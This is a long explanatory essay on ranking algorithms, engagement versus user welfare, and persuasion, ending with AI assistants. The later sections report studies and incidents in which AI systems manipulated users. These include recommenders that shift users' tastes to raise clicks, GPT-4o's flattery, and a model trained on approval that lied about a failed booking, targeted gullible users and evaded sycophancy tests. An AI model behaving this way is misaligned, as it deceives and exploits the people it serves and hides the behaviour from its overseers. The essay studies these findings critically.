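Immorlica and colleagues conclude from the model that publishing ranking weights, as X did, may raise the quality of what people read. Tricks take more effort when the weights are secret, because creators have to work out what the system rewards. When users are all alike, this extra effort lowers the average quality of what they read, since creators could have spent it on quality. But higher quality doesn't necessarily help users, because when tricks take no effort, creators add enough of them to cancel out the benefit.

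The team also checked their model against survey data on tweets from 1,730 people. The model predicts that quality and tricks will appear together, because a post with many tricks needs some quality to remain worth reading. Using likes as a measure of quality and the author's perceived anger as a measure of tricks, they found a correlation of 0.13 in Twitter's engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the model. Likes are a form of engagement, so angry tweets might attract more of them without being better. The data also doesn't show whether random recommendation would leave users happier.

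### What it takes to steer a feed

Users could also try to train the algorithm by ignoring whatever they don't want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead a user has to think for this to be worthwhile.

Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener's deliberate self decides whether to start listening, and their impulsive self determines how long they continue. The singer's songs hold people for longer, so an algorithm that maximises listening time favours them. The algorithm learns what kind of user someone is from what they accept and refuse, so this listener has to turn down songs they would have enjoyed in order to get calm music.

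The sacrifice comes first and the benefit later. Let r_calm and r_singer be the rewards from the two kinds of music. If too few other users want the calm music, refusing the singer pays off only when

planning horizon > r_calm / (r_calm − r_singer)

The horizon is roughly the number of future recommendations the user takes into account. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer is worth 5, the user has to look more than 2 recommendations ahead to steer the algorithm. That rises to 5 if the singer is worth 8, and to 20 if the singer is worth 9.5. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one. Each wrong recommendation then does little harm, but the harm adds up for as long as the person uses the service. Users who don't look far enough ahead accept everything, and the algorithm keeps recommending what holds them longest.

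A small button can help. Suppose users can pay a cost c, such as an extra click, to show that they don't want an item. They no longer have to refuse it every time to make the point. If m is the average time people spend on the calm music divided by the time they spend on the singer, and c is small enough, the required horizon falls to

(r_calm − m × r_singer + c) / (r_calm − r_singer)

With rewards of 10 and 8, m = 0.5 and c = 1, the horizon drops from 5 to 3.5. A "Not interested" button could work this way if the platform acts on it.

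Shirali assumes that users know how much they value each option and that the algorithm already has a model of how each type of user behaves. Both assumptions make it easier for users to steer the algorithm than it would be in reality. A real user may not know which signals the algorithm uses, how much weight each one has, or whether refusing past recommendations changed anything.

### The case for trusting behaviour

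People choose to open these apps, often several times a day, and can usually stop whenever they like. Economists have long treated such choices as the best evidence of what people want, an approach called revealed preference. If somebody keeps returning to a feed, the simplest explanation is that they get something out of it.

There is also direct evidence that personalised ranking is useful. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to the viewing of two million Netflix users. They estimate that engagement would fall by 4 per cent if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation, and by 12 per cent if it recommended what was popular. They also examined why people who were recommended a title were more likely to watch it than average users who weren't. Putting the title on the screen accounted for 7 per cent of the difference, these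 people's greater likelihood of watching it anyway for 51 per cent, and showing it to those on whom a recommendation had the most effect for 42 per cent. They decline to make precise claims about how much this is worth to users.

The Netflix experiment found more signs that users benefited. With the updated recommender, people watched 0.37 per cent more hours, gave 0.57 per cent more positive ratings and watched 1.3 per cent more titles for at least 15 minutes. The average title was not clearly better, perhaps because people also tried some they would otherwise have skipped. But they still found more to like, which is hard to explain if the recommender had only become better at exploiting their impulses.

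Shops offer a stronger test because shoppers pay for what they choose. This lets economists estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* uses a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a bestseller list with personalised rankings. People searched and bought more. The algorithm gave some weight to the retailer's profit, but the study estimates that consumers still gained substantially. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) points out that those gains were uneven.

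Personalisation can also change prices. Aaron Kaye of MIT estimates that personalised hotel rankings would raise consumer surplus by 2.3 per cent of booking revenue if hotels kept their prices fixed. Once hotels adjust their prices, the gain becomes a loss of 5 per cent. Much as in the model of clickbait, a benefit may disappear when others react.

This evidence shows that personalised rankings are often better than simple alternatives such as a list of bestsellers, but not that maximising engagement is the best way to personalise. Return visits don't show that either. In the two-selves model, users keep coming back as long as they expect to gain anything at all, even when excessive use has wiped out nearly all the value. Returning therefore shows only that people consider the service better than nothing, which is mostly consistent with the critics' models.

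### Who decides what is good for users?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones. Critics could call this paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Someone who regrets an evening of comedy clips may have enjoyed it and only feel that they ought to have read a book. People may also answer surveys with what they would like to be true of themselves. A platform that ranked by its own idea of a well-spent evening would have a great deal of power over what people see, and no obvious way of finding out that it was wrong.

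The objection to overriding users' behaviour is convincing when a platform decides for them what they should want, but much weaker when it asks them and follows their answers. Ranking by behaviour isn't neutral either, since a feed has to be in some order and this method gives an impulsive tap the same weight as a considered choice. People who set a time limit on an app have already said they want their considered choice to override their impulses, so ignoring the limit doesn't respect their choices.

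Uğurel and Yabe propose a system that suggests an outing only if it is probably worth the travel, since a bad choice wastes a journey as well as an evening. Otherwise the system can recommend something safer or make no recommendation and let people decide for themselves. Making no recommendation is the least paternalistic remedy, but the system still has to estimate what an outing is worth to someone, which behavioural data doesn't show.

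### Data that would test the models

The two-selves model is the easiest to test. A platform could ask people after each session whether the time was worthwhile. The model predicts that beyond a certain length, longer sessions bring less utility if p is greater than q, and more if q is greater than p. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. If they wanted 5 items and consumed 8, then p/(1 − p) is 3, which makes p equal to 0.75. Researchers would have to treat the answers with some caution, for the reasons critics of paternalism give.

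Without surveying users, a platform can look for signs that its feed holds them longer than they want. If a change lengthens the average session but fewer people open the app, the content has probably become more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest inserting a reminder to take a break. People who still want more will carry on, while those who were staying out of impulse may leave. If many people leave right after the reminder, the feed was probably holding them longer than they wanted.

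Testing the model of rare tastes requires data on how much people value an item, not just whether they choose it. A thumbs-up can't distinguish a pleasant film from one that somebody will remember for years. Researchers could show niche items to a random sample of users and ask how much they would pay for continued access to similar items. The average gain depends on whether a few users give very large amounts.

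The clickbait model is harder to test because an ordinary A/B test won't work. If a platform changes the ranking for 1 per cent of users, creators still get nearly all their views under the old system and have no reason to behave differently. The platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or subject for several months and have independent judges rate the posts before and after, because likes wouldn't be a suitable measure of quality.

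To test Shirali's model, the platform would need to know which of two kinds of content people value more, how long each kind keeps their attention, and how far ahead they think. It could then give a random group a working "Not interested" button and count how many recommendations it takes for their feeds to change. Field experiments on other ranking goals have begun to measure the gap between engagement and welfare, but they don't by themselves show which of these mechanisms causes it.

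## When does ranking become persuasion?

Ranking becomes persuasion when a system chooses items because of how they will change what the user does or wants. Suppose a video site shows a marathon film to someone who has just taken up jogging. If the site picks the film because joggers tend to watch it, the site is predicting what the viewer will watch. Any influence the film then has, such as turning the viewer into a keen runner, is a side effect. But if the site picks the film because it could turn the viewer into a keen runner, and keen runners watch more videos, the site is persuading the viewer, even if nobody at the company planned it.

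Persuasion can be honest. A health service that advertises flu vaccines to people who might otherwise forget is trying to change their behaviour, and most would be glad of the reminder. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness.

### Uplift modelling

Advertisers persuade openly, and they have a precise way of choosing whom to persuade. The usual ad auction multiplies a bid by the chance of a response. If the response is a click on the ad, every click is a result of showing it. Purchases are different, because some people would have bought the product anyway. Uplift modelling estimates the difference that the ad makes:

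uplift(x) = P(buy | ad, x) − P(buy | no ad, x)

Here x is what the advertiser knows about the customer. Take a shop that can email its customers an ad for running shoes:

| Customer | Chance of buying with the ad | Chance without it | Uplift (percentage points) | Extra sales per 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customer | 60% | 59% | +1 | 10 |
| Customer tired of emails | 40% | 48% | −8 | −80 |
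| Occasional visitor | 25% | 10% | +15 | 150 |
| Someone who never runs | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

A model that predicts purchases would rank the regular customer first, but the occasional visitor is the best target. If a sale brings in $20 and an email costs 50 cents, emailing the regular customer loses 30 cents on average, while emailing the occasional visitor gains $2.50. The predictive model would also rank the customer who is tired of emails second, although the email makes that customer less likely to buy. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) gives the standard names for the four groups: sure things, do-not-disturbs, persuadables and lost causes.

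Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the ad, so the shop has to run an experiment. It emails the ad to a random half of its customers and not to the rest. *Uplift Regression* (2019) describes the simplest method, in which the shop trains one model on each half and subtracts one prediction from the other. According to *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020), uplift models have chosen better targets than random selection or ordinary prediction in applications such as email advertising.

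*Affordable Uplift* (2019) points out that the experiment costs money because the shop has to skip some good prospects and email some poor ones. Doing without the experiment is risky. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) cites large field experiments in which estimates made without randomisation differed substantially from the randomised results.

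Uplift doesn't depend on why someone is persuadable. The occasional visitor may not have known that the shop sold running shoes, or may find it hard to resist a countdown clock. The two cases look the same in the data, although only the second raises a worry about manipulation.

A recommender without an uplift model can also end up targeting persuadable people. The 2025 estimates from Netflix suggest its recommender already does this to some extent.

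### How a recommender can gain by changing its users

A ranker that predicts the next click has no reason to care what the user will want next month. Some companies, including YouTube and Meta, have also worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. It maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

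where r₁ is the reward from the first recommendation, r₂ from the second, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With γ at 0 the system is myopic, meaning that it considers only the present recommendation.

A recommender that plans for future clicks can help users, since it might show more variety to avoid boring them. But it can also get more clicks by changing what users like. If someone is equally likely to click on politics or cooking, a recommender that has to pick one will be right about half the time. If that person becomes absorbed in politics and ignores cooking, the recommender can show politics and be right more often.

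*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes how a recommender can change people's interests or change who uses the service. A news site full of inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and the recommender's predictions then improve because the remaining readers are more alike.

Krueger and colleagues found that making the system myopic, an apparently easy fix, can fail. They tested a simple program that repeatedly chose between two actions. "Cooperating" reduced its immediate reward by 0.5 points but increased its next reward by 1 point. A myopic program should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then trained a population of such programs, regularly replacing the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program was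 still trained only on its immediate reward, but those that had just cooperated were scoring better, so they were copied.

The team used the same selection method on a simulated news recommender. It made the predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. In the simple tests, the team had a remedy that worked, which was to move the programs between environments so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This remedy did not work well for the news recommender.

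Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their simulation by assuming that seeing an article always increased a user's interest in the topic, so the result doesn't show how easily real readers change. The way engineers select a system can still create an incentive to change users, even if they never alter its objective. A platform that trains its rankers on immediate clicks, then keeps whichever version brings the most people back after a month, also selects for long-run effects. The effect could be small, though, because choosing between a handful of versions exerts much weaker selection than thousands of automated rounds.

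### User tampering in a simulated news feed

A political example illustrates the incentive. Suppose someone clicks on 40 per cent of the left-wing articles they see and 10 per cent of the right-wing ones, and each right-wing article annoys them enough to raise their click rate on left-wing articles by 5 percentage points, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. A feed of 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. A feed of 7 right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18.

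Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender in a simulation with five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist what they already liked, because the centrist's tastes couldn't be changed in this simulation.

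Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect what people later wanted. This test helps separate persuasion from side effects, because a system that influences people only incidentally would make the same recommendations in both worlds.

The result depends on the assumption that people become more polarised when they see opposing views. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite research on social media that found such an effect, but they acknowledge that their version of it is greatly simplified. Tampering also brought little benefit in their simulation, since a crude alternative that picked sources at random for the first ten articles, then stuck with whichever had done best, got about as many clicks. Even so, the recommender learned to tamper every time they retrained it.

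### Penalising preference shifts

An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating these shifts before a company launches a recommender. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, then use it to simulate how a user's tastes would develop under the new system. They compare the result with the user's initial tastes and with the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations. They call the changes under random recommendations natural preference shifts.

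They also add the baselines to the training objective:

score = fit with current tastes + fit with initial tastes + fit with natural tastes

They tested this on simulated users whose choices became more predictable as their tastes moved towards certain points. These are the average totals when the system could learn directly from the simulated users:

| Recommender | Fit with current tastes (engagement) | Fit with initial tastes | Fit with natural tastes |
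|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but only from users whose tastes it had changed. Judged by their original tastes, what they consumed had no value. The myopic recommender caused a milder version of the same shift, so a recommender can change users' tastes without planning ahead.

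In Carroll and colleagues' figures, engagement with the penalised system is 30 per cent lower than with the long-horizon system without the penalty, and 8 per cent lower than with the myopic system, though they describe the reduction as slight. A company that rejects any change that reduces engagement would not adopt the penalty.

They designed the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users, and they warn that real settings may not work that way. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much users' preferences are manipulated in practice. Live experiments don't necessarily measure this either. In the 2025 Netflix experiment, for example, people may have watched different titles only because they were shown different ones. To find out whether their tastes had changed, Netflix would have to give both groups the same recommender afterwards and see whether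 any difference remained.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Experiments have tested whether ranking can influence real people, mostly using systems that did no long-term planning. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the best-known one, which covered 689,003 Facebook users for one week in January 2012. Facebook left out a share of the posts containing positive words for some users, and a share of those containing negative words for others. Each user had a fixed chance, between 10 and 90 per cent, of missing any such post. Two control groups missed a similar proportion of posts at random.

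Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in what people wrote themselves. These are the changes relative to the control groups, in percentage points of all words written:

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

People's posts moved in the direction of what they saw, but the largest change was one word in a thousand. The standardised effect sizes ranged from 0.001 to 0.02, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small. The researchers argue, fairly, that even an effect of 0.001 would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook, but that total doesn't make the effect on any one person larger.

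The study also measured what people wrote rather than how they felt, and someone may write more cheerfully because their friends do, without feeling any happier. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) found related evidence without altering anyone's feed. Rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. That study also relied on posts, and Kramer co-wrote it.

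People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer. A company that ranked its feed only to increase this kind of engagement would therefore have a reason to show people emotional posts, whatever the effect on their mood.

Facebook had relied on its general data policy instead of asking the users for specific consent. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, noted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but was still concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

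### The search engine manipulation effect

Biased search results have shifted opinions much more than this, at least in the laboratory. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson named this the search engine manipulation effect in 2015. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, they ran five randomised experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India, and reported that biased rankings could shift the voting preferences of 20 to 80 per cent of undecided voters.

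Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the design with 1,137 Americans and three subjects unrelated to elections. Participants confirmed that they had no strong opinion on the subject, read a short summary of each side and chose a side. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine with 30 real web pages. One group saw pages favouring one side at the top, another saw the pages in the opposite order, and a control group saw pages for the two sides alternate. Afterwards, everyone chose a side again.

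The main measure, "manipulation power", is the percentage increase in the number of people who choose the favoured side. It was 25.0 per cent for artificial intelligence, 30.9 per cent for fracking and 17.8 per cent for whether people are born gay. These figures are easy to mistake for the share of people who changed sides. In the first experiment, the number on the favoured side rose by 25 per cent, from 124 to 155 out of 246 people. Its share therefore rose from 50 to 63 per cent, so on balance about one person in eight changed sides.

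An earlier election experiment, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, found a larger shift of 44.1 per cent among 208 people. The biased results seem to have worked mainly by lowering people's opinion of the other candidate, which fell from 7.07 to 4.42 out of 10, while their opinion of the favoured candidate barely changed.

The experiments are randomised and the effect is large, but the conditions were unusually favourable to producing it. Participants had no firm opinion, got nearly all their information from one source and answered straight after reading, whereas voters hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns for months. All these results also come from one research programme.

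*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) also tested the effect, randomly giving people either the most or the least biased ordering of up to ten results. The amount of bias helped predict how far people's opinions moved, but only when they clicked through to the articles. A biased ranking seems to change opinions mainly by affecting which articles people read, not just by putting one side's headlines at the top. The same risk applies when an AI system summarises the results, as in *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, where biased information strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting.

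This evidence shows that a ranking can influence people even if its designers only want to put the most relevant pages first, because on a disputed question those pages may favour one side. None of it shows that Google or any other search engine has deliberately ranked results to change opinions.

### Ads matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ads work better when they suit the viewer's personality. Facebook didn't let advertisers choose people by personality, so the researchers targeted people by the pages they had liked. Liking "Stargate", for example, was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion.

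In the first of three campaigns, a British beauty retailer showed women an ad written for introverts or one written for extraverts. The campaign reached 3.13 million people and led to 390 purchases. Women who saw an ad matching their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy, with 15 purchases per 100,000 people instead of 10. Matching had no effect on clicks.

The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness, the taste for new ideas and experiences. It reached 84,176 people and led to 500 installations. People were 1.31 times as likely to install the app when the ad matched their level of openness, and almost all of this increase came from people low in openness. The third campaign compared a tailored ad for a puzzle game with the company's standard one. The tailored ad raised the odds of installation by 15 per cent among 534,250 people, though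 most of them did not install the game whichever ad they saw.

The main objection to the study by Matz and colleagues is that Facebook chose who saw each ad. Advertisers can define an audience, but the platform's algorithm then looks for the people in it who are most likely to respond. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that each ad therefore reaches a different mix of users, so comparisons between ads are unreliable. Suppose 4 in 10,000 keen shoppers buy the product, compared with 1 in 10,000 other users, whichever ad they see. If keen shoppers make up 70 per cent of the people who see one ad and 30 per cent of those who see the other, the first ad will appear to sell 1.63 times as much, even though the two ads are equally effective. That is a bigger difference than Matz and colleagues found.

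The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a real test in which this happened. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* concludes from a check of its own field study that Meta probably did not distribute the ads at random. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* recommends assigning ads by geographical area as one way around the problem.

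In the beauty campaign, each ad sold more to its own audience. This partly answers the objection that the algorithm showed one ad to keener shoppers, because that ad would then have sold more to both audiences. But the algorithm could have found different people for each ad within each audience, and that could still explain the result. The campaigns also had no group that saw no ad, so they can show that one ad did better than another, but not that either did better than no ad.

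Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because the researchers decide who sees what. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people said how much they would pay for an iPhone after seeing ads an AI system wrote for different personalities. After seeing the ad for extraverts, people said they would pay about $33 more for each standard deviation increase in their extraversion. This supports the idea that matching ads to personality works, but what people say they would pay is weaker evidence than what they actually pay.

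### Is it manipulation or learning?

People develop new interests through what they read and watch, so a recommender that never changed anyone would be a poor one. Deciding which changes are acceptable is difficult. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence, but a record of clicks doesn't show why someone changed their mind.

Carroll and colleagues avoid the question by treating any large departure from the baselines as suspicious. They admit this will penalise some harmless systems. For example, someone who discovers jazz through a good recommender has moved away from both their initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

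The definition of user tampering has a similar problem. A cooking site might give beginners simple recipes they find a little dull so that they will enjoy harder ones later. The site would give up some clicks now to get more later by changing what people like. This would count as tampering, as would the methods of many good teachers.

Ranking that leaves people's beliefs alone isn't neutral either. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found across 21 studies that people's search terms reflect what they already believe. If a search engine returns only results that closely match those terms, people learn less that might change their minds. Showing broader results influences them more, and that may be a good reason to do so.

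Another approach is to ask whether the influence would still work if people knew about it, since a trick is more likely than an argument to fail once people notice it. But *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that people rated political ads matched to their personality as more persuasive even after a warning, so disclosing the method doesn't guarantee that people can resist it.

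Platforms could ask users whether they are happy with how their tastes have changed, but the change itself may influence the answer. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system trained on human feedback can improve its score by changing the people who give the feedback. Someone whose feed has drawn them deep into politics may sincerely say that the feed has never been better. They might have been appalled a year earlier, but that doesn't show the change was bad, since someone who now loves opera might once have been appalled by the prospect too.

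## Are AI assistants repeating the shift?

AI assistants are repeating part of the shift. OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on users' approval, then withdrew it in April 2025 because it flattered people. In February 2026 the company began to show ads below ChatGPT's answers. But people usually use an assistant to finish a task, as they do a search engine, and its maker can charge them directly for doing the task well.

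### From a list of links to one reply

An AI assistant combines search with recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a simple example, a bookshop assistant with a catalogue of 5,495 e-books. When a customer says what they feel like reading, a language model writes a search query, and a search tool returns the five books whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The model then describes these books in its own words and can explain why one of them would suit the customer.

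An assistant asked for a book might find five candidates, which is retrieval, choose among them, which is recommendation, and then argue for its choice. A ranked list has no equivalent of that last step. If a search engine puts a poor result first, the user can usually still see the other nine, with titles their publishers wrote. An assistant can leave a book out or describe it so flatly that the user is unlikely to want it.

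### The reward behind the reply

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on examples of ideal replies and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, follows OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, and is liked by users.

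OpenAI doesn't give a formula, but in the simplest case the total would be a weighted sum, like a feed's value model.

Suppose somebody asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The numbers here are invented, and the quality signal has a weight of 1:

| Reply | Quality | Chance of a thumbs-up | Reward if approval has a weight of 0.3 | Reward if approval has a weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
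| Points out the main flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.87 | 1.23 |

With the lower weight, training favours the reply that points out the flaw. With the higher one it favours praise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

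A few expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. It had used approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so the A/B test was unlikely to reveal that relying on approval was the problem.

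By Sunday 27 April the fault was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would also test for sycophancy before each launch, let volunteers try some models early, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results were good.

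The two posts discuss the decision openly but don't isolate the cause of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift larger. OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the thumbs signal to measure how much larger.

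### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already simulated the effects of training on approval. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on ratings of its replies from other language models that played the users.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the model learned to give it. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed. Users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

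The team then ran the therapy-style chats with only 2 per cent of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else suitable advice. Tailoring the advice in this way gets more approval, because if 98 users out of 100 reward honest advice and 2 reward encouragement, honest advice to everyone gets 98 thumbs-up, while tailored advice gets 100. The background notes on the vulnerable users included a hint that they were gullible, but the result also held without it.

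Such a model is hard to detect. It scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped more. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

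Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they tested no real users. They accept that their simulated users don't represent most people, but argue that a small minority who respond this way would be enough for the problem to arise. The experiments therefore can't show how often commercial assistants behave like this. They do point to a risk specific to user feedback, which is that a model can pick up a lot about a user during the conversation and adapt to their weaknesses. It has no such information about a paid rater who grades its reply later.

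### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Companies and campaigns can also train a model to win over an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, statements for real election candidates and social media posts about real news stories. A panel of 20 simulated people compared two versions of each message, and El and Zou trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In one variant, which produced the figures below, the model also learned to predict the panel's comments. Another language model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false or misleading claims:

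| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

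Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In the sixth, Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it is. The "188.6%" rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts. The "6.3% increase in sales" means that a trained model won 56.3 per cent of its contests against the untrained one, not that sales rose by 6.3 per cent. The abstract also combines results from different models. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

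Part of the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. It is less clear that the audience's preferences caused the misleading claims. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while its win rate barely changed, so some of the increase may come from the extra training itself. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have been a useful comparison.

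### How far can an assistant steer a purchase?

Salvi and colleagues cite many studies in which language models were at least as persuasive as people, but most of those studies measured participants' stated opinions, often on political issues. In their own two experiments, in January and February 2026, they measured a choice by asking 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book to receive after the study. Some readers used a search page and others talked to an assistant running one of five leading models. For everyone, the researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

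Each group had about 400 people:

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

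Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, about 20 per cent of people would have chosen one without any promotion. The persuasive assistant therefore raised that share by about 41 percentage points. The instruction to persuade had a far larger effect than the switch from a search page to a conversation, which made no significant difference by itself.

The assistants rarely made outright false claims. On average, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and they tended to attach caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book, though the researchers didn't vary the caveats at random.

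The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that labels are useless, because the researchers had planned group sizes to detect a difference of about 10 points, and they recruited the people who saw labels a few weeks after those who didn't.

The researchers also offered everyone a dollar in place of their book. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants created real conviction. But most people in every group preferred the dollar, so few participants can have wanted their book very much. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive assistant, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept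 the book. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance.

People took part in a single session, with a median length of about 11 minutes, so the study can't show whether the influence would last. The stakes were also low, since the books cost $7.40 on average and came from a list that already matched the request. A random sponsored book may have suited people about as well as any other. Steering someone towards an unsuitable loan would be much more serious, and the experiments didn't test whether it would be as easy.

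### Advertising in assistants

In October 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort" (Localogy, *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform, and ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users.

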